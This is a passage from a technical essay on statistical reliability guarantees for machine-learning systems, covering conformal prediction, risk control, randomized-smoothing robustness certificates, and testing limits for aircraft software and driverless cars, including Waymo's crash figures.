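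Kladny and colleagues acknowledge such guarantees but think they become meaningful only with very large calibration sets. The table suggests that smaller sets can be enough. Fifty cases are enough for a 90 percent guarantee, but the engineer has to aim for 96 percent on average, which makes the lists longer. With fewer than 29 cases, even the largest score isn't high enough to give the guarantee. The number of error-free tests needed for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 is also 29, because the calculation is the same.

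Vovk notes that his result is close to Langford's test-set bound. In a test, the engineer fixes the network and counts the errors, while in calibration she fixes the number of misses (84 for 1,000 parts) and moves the threshold until the calibration set produces that number. The two-parameter guarantee is easy to obtain because split conformal prediction keeps calibration data separate from training data. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that no comparable finite-sample results were then known for other distribution-free methods.

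### Good coverage on average, poor coverage in a group

Even a very large calibration set doesn't make coverage equal for different kinds of part. Suppose one defective part in ten comes from an old mould whose surface marks confuse the network. The lists include the true defect for 50 percent of these parts and 94.4 percent of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.944, or 90 percent, so the guarantee holds, but repairers can't rely on the lists for parts from the old mould.

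Angelopoulos and Bates describe a worse case, in which the lists always cover one group, which makes up 90 percent of the population, and never cover the other. In medicine, the badly covered group may be patients who are hard to diagnose, for whom a doctor most needs a reliable list.

If the engineer knows in advance which groups matter, she can calibrate each one separately. A thousand calibration parts would include about 100 from the old mould, and she would use the 91st smallest of their scores as that mould's threshold. Average coverage is then at least 90 percent for each group. The old mould's lists get longer, and its coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points because its threshold depends on only 100 parts.

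Vovk shows that the groups can also depend on the true label. The engineer decides whether to list a fault by comparing its score only with the scores of calibration parts that have that fault. This controls the miss rate for each fault separately, so she can set a stricter limit for cracks than for scratches. Vovk's example is a spam filter, where losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting a spam message through.

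Ideally, coverage would be at least 90 percent for every possible photograph. Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. Any method that did would have to include each label with at least 90 percent probability for practically every photograph, so its lists would contain at least nine of the ten faults on average. If the network predicted a number, such as the length of a crack, the method would usually have to return an infinitely long interval.

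The reason is that a finite sample can't rule out small exceptions. For any photograph and any fault, there could be a second factory that is identical except that this photograph and a few nearly indistinguishable ones always show that fault. If the exception is small enough, the calibration data will almost certainly look the same in both factories. The method has to list the fault for that photograph in the second factory, and since the data don't distinguish the two factories, it has to list it in the first one too. The same reasoning applies to the other nine faults. The theorem excludes inputs that recur with positive probability, because the engineer can eventually collect enough examples of each one.

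An overall guarantee still limits how many inputs can have low coverage. Colombo uses Markov's inequality to show that if average coverage is 1 − α, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. (Here δ is a share of inputs, not a misleading-sample probability.) With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at least 80 percent of photographs have at least 50 percent coverage. If the engineer asks for 99 percent overall, at least 90 percent of photographs have at least 90 percent coverage. By the same reasoning, the old mould's parts, a tenth of the total, would have at least 90 percent coverage as a group. She wouldn't need to know about the mould in advance, but every part would get a longer list.

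Recent methods aim for approximately equal coverage, and the simplest of them use a better score. Angelopoulos and Bates describe *adaptive prediction sets*, which add labels, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. This tends to give hard photographs longer lists than the basic score does.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) found that among wrong predictions, coverage fell as the network's confidence rose. Its method therefore varies the threshold according to this confidence and a *trust score*. The trust score compares the distance from an input to the nearest training example of any other class with the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. A low score suggests that the prediction is wrong. The method reduced differences in coverage on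 four large image collections. It also improved coverage across skin types on a collection of clinical photographs, without using information about skin type.

More data won't necessarily remove the differences. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, trace them to errors in the learned score, the limited size of the calibration set, and a mismatch between the threshold and what a particular input requires. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, prove for a common type of prediction interval that, under certain conditions, as the data grow, coverage at each input settles at a fixed value, which can be far from the target.

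Two recent tools help an engineer find such differences. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to predict from the input whether the list will contain the right answer. If coverage were 90 percent everywhere, no classifier could do better than a constant prediction of 90 percent. If one does better on data it was not trained on, coverage varies, and the size of its advantage gives an estimated lower bound on how much. Zhou and colleagues also train a classifier, but they separate shortfalls in coverage from excesses. In the old mould example, coverage differs from the target by 8 percentage points on average, half from shortfalls, which are dangerous, and half from excesses, which make some lists longer than necessary.

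Angelopoulos and Bates also recommend checking coverage separately for each list length. This matters at the repair bench because repairers will probably act on a one-fault list without further checks. If 60 percent of lists name one fault and are right for 85 percent of their parts, while the longer lists include the right fault for 97.5 percent of theirs, overall coverage is 90 percent. But repairers who act on the one-fault lists will start the wrong repair on 15 percent of those parts.

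### Abstaining on hard parts

The original inspection network has only two labels, so a list containing both rules out neither. Letting the network abstain on such parts and sending them to a human is more natural. The engineer sets a minimum probability, and the network labels a part only if the more probable label reaches that minimum. She then wants to limit the error rate among the parts the network labels.

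Choosing the minimum on the same data that she uses to certify it is the problem of several networks and one sample again, with each candidate minimum as a separate network. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve it by treating calibration as a series of statistical tests:

1. Fix a list of candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, calculate the probability that a system with an error rate right at the limit would do at least as well on the calibration data.
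3. Accept the settings for which this probability is low enough, after correcting for the number of tests.
4. Use any of the accepted settings, such as the one with the fewest abstentions.

If the engineer can guess which settings are safest, she can avoid the union bound's correction for the number of settings. She tests them in a fixed order, from the most cautious to the least, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. She can accept a bad setting only if she accepts the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. For a limit of 0.001 with δ = 0.05, a setting then needs only 2,995 judged parts without an error, instead of the about 9,900 that the union bound requires for 1,000 candidates.

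Suppose the inspection network makes 30 errors on 10,000 calibration parts, and the engineer wants an error rate of at most 0.001 at 95 percent confidence. She tests these settings from top to bottom:

| Minimum probability | Parts judged | Errors | Upper limit on error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 1 | 0.00079 | accept |
| 0.95 | 8,500 | 3 | 0.00091 | accept |
| 0.90 | 9,300 | 5 | 0.00113 | reject, and stop |

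She chooses 0.95, and the network abstains on 15 percent of parts. That is 1,500 parts a day, or 12.5 hours of work at 30 seconds a part. Without abstention, no amount of testing would have shown that a network with an error rate near 0.003 meets this limit.

How many errors abstaining prevents depends on who judges the other 1,500 parts. The network made 27 of its 30 errors on them, an error rate of 1.8 percent. If hurried inspectors misjudge 2 percent of the same parts, the factory pays for their time and ends up with slightly more errors than before. The certificate would still be true, because it covers only the parts that the network judges.

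Those parts may also be mostly sound, so an error rate of 0.001 could hide many missed cracks. Learn then Test can control several error rates at once, so the engineer can add a limit on missed defects and accept a setting only if it passes both tests.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried abstention on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for validation, with an error limit of 15 percent, δ = 0.1 and 1,001 candidate settings. They ignored settings that left fewer than 25 images to judge, which is too few to support a useful conclusion.

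Another experiment combined abstention with lists of labels. A detector rejected images that looked unlike the training data, and a CIFAR-10 network produced a list of labels for each of the others. The detector was allowed to reject at most 5 percent of ordinary images, and the lists to miss the right label for at most 1 percent of accepted ones. With 8,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1, the settings chosen by the most efficient testing method broke at least one limit in 10 percent of trials, the most δ allowed. The detector also rejected more than 99 percent of 10,000 images from ImageNet. That result is encouraging, but the guarantee covers only ordinary images, so the detector may not recognise other unfamiliar ones.

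### Controlling partial errors

Some errors are matters of degree. A network that outlines a tumour may miss 5 percent of it or 50 percent, and checking only whether a list contains the right answer doesn't capture the difference. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the rank argument to losses that measure the size of an error.

The engineer needs a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it increases, for example by marking a larger area as tumour. The loss for each case has to be at most some number B, and it must never rise as λ increases. She picks the smallest λ for which

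(n/(n + 1)) × average calibration loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The term B/(n + 1) is the new case's contribution to the average if its loss is the worst possible. If the inequality holds, the average loss over all n + 1 cases is therefore at most α, whatever the new case is. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss is also at most α. The full proof also accounts for the engineer choosing λ without seeing the new case, a step that requires a loss that never rises. With 1,000 cases, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.0991.

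Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this to photographs of polyps in the gut. The loss was the fraction of the polyp's pixels that the network missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10 percent, measured the loss on another 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, the loss was above 10 percent in about 45 percent of the splits.

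This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which limits only the average loss over calibration sets, like ordinary conformal coverage. So a hospital that calibrates once can't say with high confidence that its own loss is below 10 percent. This weaker guarantee needs less data. For an error limit of 0.001, conformal risk control accepts a setting that makes no errors on 999 calibration cases, while a guarantee with 95 percent confidence needs 2,995 such cases. Kladny and colleagues say that their criticism of small calibration sets doesn't generally apply to Learn then Test, whose δ already accounts for unlucky sets.

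The requirement that the loss never rises excludes some natural measures. Suppose the inspection network judges 100 parts and gets two wrong, and a stricter minimum leaves it judging only 50, including the same two. Its error rate among judged parts rises from 2 to 4 percent even though the setting is more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses that can rise, the expected loss under their method can be almost as high as B, whatever α the engineer chose. Replacing each case's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any more cautious setting restores the guarantee, but can make the output far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with applying the same correction to the average loss. The second approach gives a lower curve but uses a threshold rule without the finite-sample term.

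*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) looks for a more general condition. It splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a loss that never rises makes the procedure *stable*, which roughly means that leaving out one case doesn't make the chosen setting do much worse on that case. The second shows that stability keeps the risk under control, and it also applies to other losses if the engineer can show that the procedure is stable.

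### Removing claims from a written answer

The same methods apply to text. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply conformal risk control to a language task, using a loss based on how well the words in an answer match those in a reference answer. For longer texts, the engineer can treat an answer as separate claims and remove the doubtful ones.

Suppose a language model writes a report with ten claims about each defective part, and a program gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. An inspector marks the false claims in 1,000 calibration reports. Each report's score is the highest confidence among its false claims, or 0 if it has none. The engineer uses the 901st smallest score as her threshold and deletes every claim in new reports with confidence at or below it. By the rank argument, at least 90 percent of the edited reports will contain no false claims, on average over calibration sets.

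How much text survives depends on whether the program is more confident in true claims than in false ones. If one claim in ten is false, independently of the others, only 35 percent of unedited reports are free of errors. If the program always gives true claims higher confidence than false ones, the engineer can meet the target and keep about nine claims per report. If its confidence is unrelated to the truth, about one claim per report survives. The guarantee is the same in both cases, so the engineer also has to check how many claims are left. An edited report can be free of false claims because it contains almost no claims, and it may no longer mention the crack.

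## Certifying behaviour around an input by sampling

The guarantees so far limit how often a network errs over many parts, but they don't show whether a small change to one particular photograph would change the network's answer. An attacker can usually make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, using a change too small for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to find a distance within which no change to the image can alter a classifier's answer. The probability in this guarantee comes from random numbers that the engineer draws.

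### Voting on noisy copies

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with those values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or alter 100 pixels by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels each.

*Randomized smoothing* certifies a new classifier built from the network. This smoothed classifier gives whichever answer the network would give most often if random noise were added to the photograph. Nobody can calculate that answer exactly for a neural network, so the engineer estimates it:

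1. Choose the noise level σ and make 100 copies of the photograph, adding to every pixel a separate random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on the copies and note the most common answer.
3. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that answer.
4. Use the exact binomial bound to find a lower limit, p, on the probability that the network gives this answer for a noisy copy. The limit is too high with probability at most δ.
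5. If p is above one half, report the answer and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 copies as sound. With δ = 0.001, p is 0.989, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.29 and the radius is 0.57.

The proof bounds how many votes a change to the photograph could switch from "sound" to "defective". The change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, all the "defective" verdicts lie beyond a flat boundary, and the cloud moves straight towards it. The noise in that direction follows an ordinary bell curve, so if 98.9 percent of copies are on the "sound" side, the boundary is 2.29σ away. Any shorter move leaves more than half the copies on the "sound" side, so the majority stays the same. Cohen and colleagues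 proved that this is the worst case for networks of any size or design. They also proved that the vote alone can't justify a larger radius, because a network with such a flat boundary would give the same vote but change its answer just beyond that radius.

This version treats all other answers as one class. If the engineer also has an upper limit q on the probability of each other answer, she can use R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger when the other votes are split among several classes.

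Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit is δ^(1/100,000), by the same reasoning as for a test without an error. With δ = 0.001 this is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius the engineer can certify with 100,000 copies, even if the network gives the same answer for every possible image. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million. A larger σ raises the maximum radius, but the extra noise makes the photograph harder to classify.

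### What δ covers

A test-set bound depends on how the parts were sampled, whereas here a computer draws as much noise as the engineer likes from a distribution she has chosen. The certificate for a photograph taken in April therefore doesn't depend on whether April's parts resemble March's. Programming errors can still invalidate it, and the noise has to be unpredictable. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) assume that every query gets fresh noise, which the attacker doesn't know when choosing the change. An attacker who knew the noise could search for a photograph on which the vote was misleading.

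But δ applies to each photograph separately. With δ = 0.001 and 10,000 parts a day, the engineer could get up to ten false certificates a day on average. Setting δ = 10^−7 for each part keeps the chance of any false certificate in a day to at most 0.001, by the union bound. With 100,000 copies, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that the share of images they could certify was not very sensitive to δ.

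### What the certificate leaves out

A certified answer can be wrong. If the network calls a cracked part sound on 99,000 of its 100,000 noisy copies, the wrong answer gets the same radius of 0.57 as a right one would. Zargarbashi and colleagues report how often this happens on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, using σ = 0.5 and 2,000 noisy copies per image.

| Radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certified answers that are wrong |
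|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 24% |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 13% |

The certificate for a correct answer can guarantee a wrong answer nearby. A hairline crack that darkens 30 pixels by 25 brightness levels changes a photograph by about 0.54. If a sound part has a certificate with radius 0.57, the smoothed classifier would still call it sound with the crack in it. The engineer therefore shouldn't ask for a radius larger than the change made by the smallest defect she needs to detect.

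Everyday disturbances can also fall outside the radius. If dimmer lighting darkens every pixel of a 224 by 224 black-and-white photograph by 1 percent of the brightness range, the change has size 2.24. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.95. The model's answer may well stay the same under the dimmer lighting, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

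The noise makes classification harder, even for a network trained on noisy images. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier was right on 67 percent of images with σ = 0.25 and 44 percent with σ = 1. The share of images both classified correctly and certified was 49 percent at a radius of 0.5 with the lower noise, and 12 percent at a radius of 3 with the higher noise. They ran the certification on 500 images, so if they picked these at random, each percentage has a Hoeffding margin of about 5 points at 95 percent confidence.

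Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took them 110 seconds. At that speed, certifying a day's production of 10,000 parts would require 13 graphics cards running all day. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that most evaluations of smoothing have used at most 1,000 images.

Giving an answer without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image, and the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to force an abstention by altering the image so that the vote is nearly even.

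Using 2,000 copies, as in the more recent experiment, reduces the computation fiftyfold but also lowers the largest possible radius to about 2.7σ for δ = 0.001. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speedup, using a linear approximation of the network near each input to calculate the effect of the noise.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the vote over 1,950 noisy copies with a check on one, which approves an image if the network's probability for the answer on that copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal risk control on 200 to 500 unlabelled images, and run the full certificate only on those. Choosing the answer still takes a vote over 50 copies, so each new image needs 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000. The single-copy check certified fewer images than the full vote: 56.1 percent compared with 70.1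 percent at a radius of 0.14, and 29.0 percent compared with 54.7 percent at 0.5.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. On average over calibration sets, at most 5 percent of future images will be approved after an attacker has changed the network's answer. In the factory, that could be 500 parts a day. The guarantee also requires the calibration images to be exchangeable with the later ones (before any attack), which is again an assumption about future data. *RRISE* makes a similar trade, training a second network to predict the result of the vote and calibrating its predictions once.

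Some networks have a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, so a single run gives a certified radius with no δ. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparison, the best of these networks, from *LipNeXt*, was correct and certified on 41.2 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1 percent for smoothing.

### Sampling the neighbourhood directly

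A simpler method applies the zero-error test to random changes to one photograph. If the network's answer stays the same at 2,995 random points within a given distance, then with 95 percent confidence it changes for at most 0.1 percent of points in that neighbourhood. This is useful against random disturbances, but an attacker may find a point in that 0.1 percent. Smoothing covers every point within the radius because its answer depends on a vote, and a small change to the photograph can't alter many votes.

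*Formal verification* also covers every point, by mathematical proof, but exact proofs are too slow for large networks. Faster methods calculate a range that is sure to contain each neuron's value, then combine the ranges into limits on the output. These limits can be loose. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give a small example whose true output range is −33 to 18.9. Carrying ranges forward through the network gives −56 to 32, and a more careful method based on straight-line approximations gives −42 to 24.3. If a positive output means "sound", certification requires a lower limit above zero, so a loose limit can prevent a robust network from being certified.

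Marzari and colleagues tighten the limits by estimating each neuron's range from random points in the neighbourhood. The estimated ranges can be too narrow, so the result is not a proof. For a network of 1,000 neurons, covering 99 percent of the neighbourhood with 99 percent confidence would take about 1.15 million points per neuron, and values in the rest of the neighbourhood could still fall outside the estimated ranges by any amount. They therefore use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to estimate how far the true extremes lie beyond the sampled ones. With at least 99 percent confidence, they certified changes to the input up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as earlier probabilistic methods did, including smoothing. The confidence depends on how well the theory describes values near the extremes, whereas smoothing needs no such assumption about the network.

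### From one photograph to a whole population

A certificate for today's photographs doesn't show how robust the network will be on tomorrow's. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, address this by sampling inputs and checking the neighbourhood of each one:

1. Draw inputs independently from the distribution of interest.
2. For each input, record the probability that the network gives to its answer, and the size of the smallest change that a local check finds can alter that answer.
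3. For any probability κ, take the smallest such change among sampled inputs with a probability of at least κ. This is the radius ρ claimed for all inputs at that level.

The guarantee applies only to levels κ that at least a fraction p_min of inputs reach. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all such κ at once, less than a fraction ε/p_min of the inputs at or above κ have an actual radius below ρ, as measured by the same local check. The engineer can therefore choose κ after seeing the results.

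The calculation uses only two numbers per input, so the sample size doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network. The relevant VC dimension is 2. For ε = 10^−4 and δ = 0.01, the method needs 989,534 inputs, while checking one pair of κ and ρ fixed in advance would take about 53,000. The inputs don't need human labels, because the method checks only whether the answer changes.

The meaning of the result depends on the local check. For most experiments, Blohm and colleagues used an attack that alters an image in many small steps until the network's answer changes. This can overstate the radius, because a better attack might find a smaller change. They also used a formal verifier, which can only understate the radius. The verifier is slower, so they relaxed ε to 0.0025 and sampled 31,635 inputs. Each run with the verifier took about 8 minutes for a network with 39,000 weights and four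 hours for one with 1.7 million. With the attack, runs on a network with 9.5 million weights took at most about five hours on average.

They then compared the claimed radii with 10,000 test images in each of 230 runs. The results agreed with the guarantee in 211 runs, 78 of 80 with the verifier and 133 of 150 with the attack. At δ = 0.01, we would expect only two or three failures. Most of the failures were slight, and the highest measured share of images below the claimed radius was 1.7 percent, compared with the 1 percent that the guarantee allowed.

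The sampling probably explains some of the excess. Blohm and colleagues didn't have a million fresh images, so they added noise to images held back from training. CIFAR-10 has about 10,000 of these, and noisy copies of the same photograph are far from independent draws. They attribute most of the failures to a few unrepresentative splits of the data. They also prove that if the sampled distribution differs from the real one by at most Λ in the probability of any event, the limit rises to (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With ε = 10^−4 and p_min = 0.01, a difference of 0.001 raises it from 1 percent to 12 percent.

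### Using proofs to improve a test

*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) works in the other direction, from proofs about neighbourhoods to a limit on true error. It assumes that a verifier has proved the network correct throughout some region and that the engineer knows what share of inputs fall in it. In the paper's example, 100 tests with 5 percent errors and δ = 0.05 give a margin of 12.2 percentage points under Hoeffding's inequality. Walker and Lomuscio calculate that a verified region containing 4.5 percent of inputs would reduce this margin by a tenth, and one containing 21 percent would halve it. Halving the margin by testing alone would take four times as many tests.

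The halved margin comes from solving a formula numerically. The closed-form theorem reduces the margin by only about 9 percent for the same region. In this example, the exact binomial bound is tighter than both and requires no verification. Five errors in 100 tests give an upper limit of 10.2 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for the halved Hoeffding margin.

A verified region would help more if the engineer could use it to choose which parts to test. If 90 percent of parts fell in the region, the model could have an error rate of 0.01 on the rest and still meet an overall limit of 0.001. The engineer would then need 299 error-free tests on parts outside the region, instead of 2,995 on all parts. She would still have to photograph about 3,000 parts to find that many outside the region, but the inspector would judge only a tenth of them.

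Finding a region that large is difficult because verifiers usually work on small neighbourhoods around particular images, and a new photograph rarely falls inside one. If camera noise typically changes each pixel by 1 percent of the brightness range, two photographs of the same part differ by about 3.2, far more than the radii certified above. Walker and Lomuscio show how to estimate the region's share of inputs by counting how many fresh inputs fall in it, but leave putting the method into practice to future work. The method looks more feasible for a system like the chemical reactor's controller, which has only two inputs, than for photographs.

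## Failure rates too low to test: aircraft software and driverless cars

The engineer would need about 39 billion error-free tests for a brake component that must never fail in ten years. Aircraft software and driverless cars pose the same problem, and people who work on them have tried hard to find ways around it.

### A test lasting 342,000 years

Suppose the software that controls an aircraft must meet the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, 10^−9 per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate, the zero-error formula works for hours as well as for parts. With δ = 0.05, it requires ln(20)/10^−9, or about 3 × 10^9 hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

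*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that no statistical method avoids impractically long tests for such low failure rates. It considers a system with a 10^−9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A test to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often runs until the third failure, which takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies. The tester could stop earlier and pass the system once the copies have run for a total of 8.2 billion hours with fewer than three failures, but that still takes 93 years.

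Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 16 months for a system that handles one input a day. For a flight controller, which handles ten or more a second, the time goes back to 1.14 million years. They add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. In the inspection network, for example, the human verdicts take far longer than the computing.

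### Extrapolating from repairs

Programmers repair software when it fails, so a program usually gets better during testing. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the test record and extrapolates the curve to the latest version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair removes about three quarters of the remaining failure rate. With ten inputs a second, a 10^−9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight allows 2.8 × 10^−15 failures per input, which the curve reaches after 23 repairs. But the programmers can't repair the 23rd bug until it causes a failure, which happens about once in 10^14 inputs, or once in 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A better curve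 wouldn't help much, because the last bug before the target would still cause failures extremely rarely.

Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 time units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the mean had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. The bugs that cause failures most often show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

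A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how serious that fault might be. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that running the new version for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair. This applies even more to a neural network, since retraining it to fix one error can change every weight.

### Multiplying the failure rates of separate versions

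Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. Suppose each version fails on one execution in a million. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about 3 × 10^−12 of executions. At one execution a second, that is about 10^−8 failures per hour, and a tester could measure the three failure rates used to calculate it in weeks.

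The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli put the probability of failure in an hour anywhere between zero and about one in 100. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

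A test without any joint failures doesn't establish independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails 10^−5 times per hour and joint failures occur 10^−7 times per hour. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10^−10 per hour, more than 300 times too low. To rule out this error, she would have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

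### What a record without failures supports

Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone may conclude from a period of perfect operation. If they start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of t more hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The system therefore has a one-half chance of running for as long again without a failure. It would need to have already run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

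Someone with a stronger prior belief that the software is reliable will predict a longer run without failure after the same test. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, if they give even odds of b failure-free hours before testing, they will give even odds of b + t₀ more after t₀ hours of testing without a failure. To reach even odds of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, they must already have given even odds of 999,000 before it, so the test contributes only a thousandth of the total.

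A good track record is one possible source for such a prior. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated probability that the next one will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next system fails is still one in twelve, even if the new project is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini think that combining this record with a long test without failures would help, but not dramatically.

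They argue that even if engineers met an extreme reliability target, the engineers wouldn't know until the product had been in use for a very long time. They don't claim that very reliable software is impossible. Bell's telephone switches in the US, which contained complex software, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes out of service a year until a large outage in 1990.

### How far a driverless car must drive

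Driverless cars have an easier target, because human drivers kill people much more often than aircraft systems do. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in a report for RAND, an American research institute, start from the 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles, or ln(20)/(1.09 × 10^−8), without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the report's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

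Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) cites RAND's figure of about 5 billion miles for cars 20 percent safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. The difference of 11 is about 1.6 times the usual random variation in such a count, so even a test this long would detect the improvement only about half the time.

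### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
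|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The difference is statistically clear in all three comparisons. This holds even for serious crashes, because the upper end of the 95 percent interval for a count of three is about 8.8, which is 85 percent below 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but the crash data come from reports that federal rules require, and Waymo publishes the data for others to check.

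The choice of human drivers for comparison can still affect the result. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, criticises comparisons between low-risk driving and human averages that include high-risk conditions. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each city but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day, and its benchmark includes drunk drivers. But Waymo does not correct the last two rows for unreported human crashes, which probably makes the human record look better than it was. These problems could change the percentages, but they seem unlikely to explain a difference between 58 crashes and three.

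The same post argues that a good average can hide a transfer of risk from some people to others. Waymo's figures show no sign of this for the groups it reports separately. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 percent, those that injured cyclists by 86 percent, and those that injured motorcyclists by 82 percent.

Some of the narrower comparisons remain unresolved. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with 13 expected, and a difference that small could be chance. In the Atlanta area it reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 15 percent of the time.

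Nor can the data settle whether Waymo causes fewer deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total falls just short of RAND's 275 million, and that number assumes no deaths at all. At the 2013 rate, we would expect about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. If its cars had been in no fatal crashes, the 95 percent upper limit would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. If all three of the serious crashes had been fatal, it would be 2.9. (The comparison is rough, since the national rate counts deaths and includes freeways, while Waymo counts its own vehicles' crashes on surface streets.)

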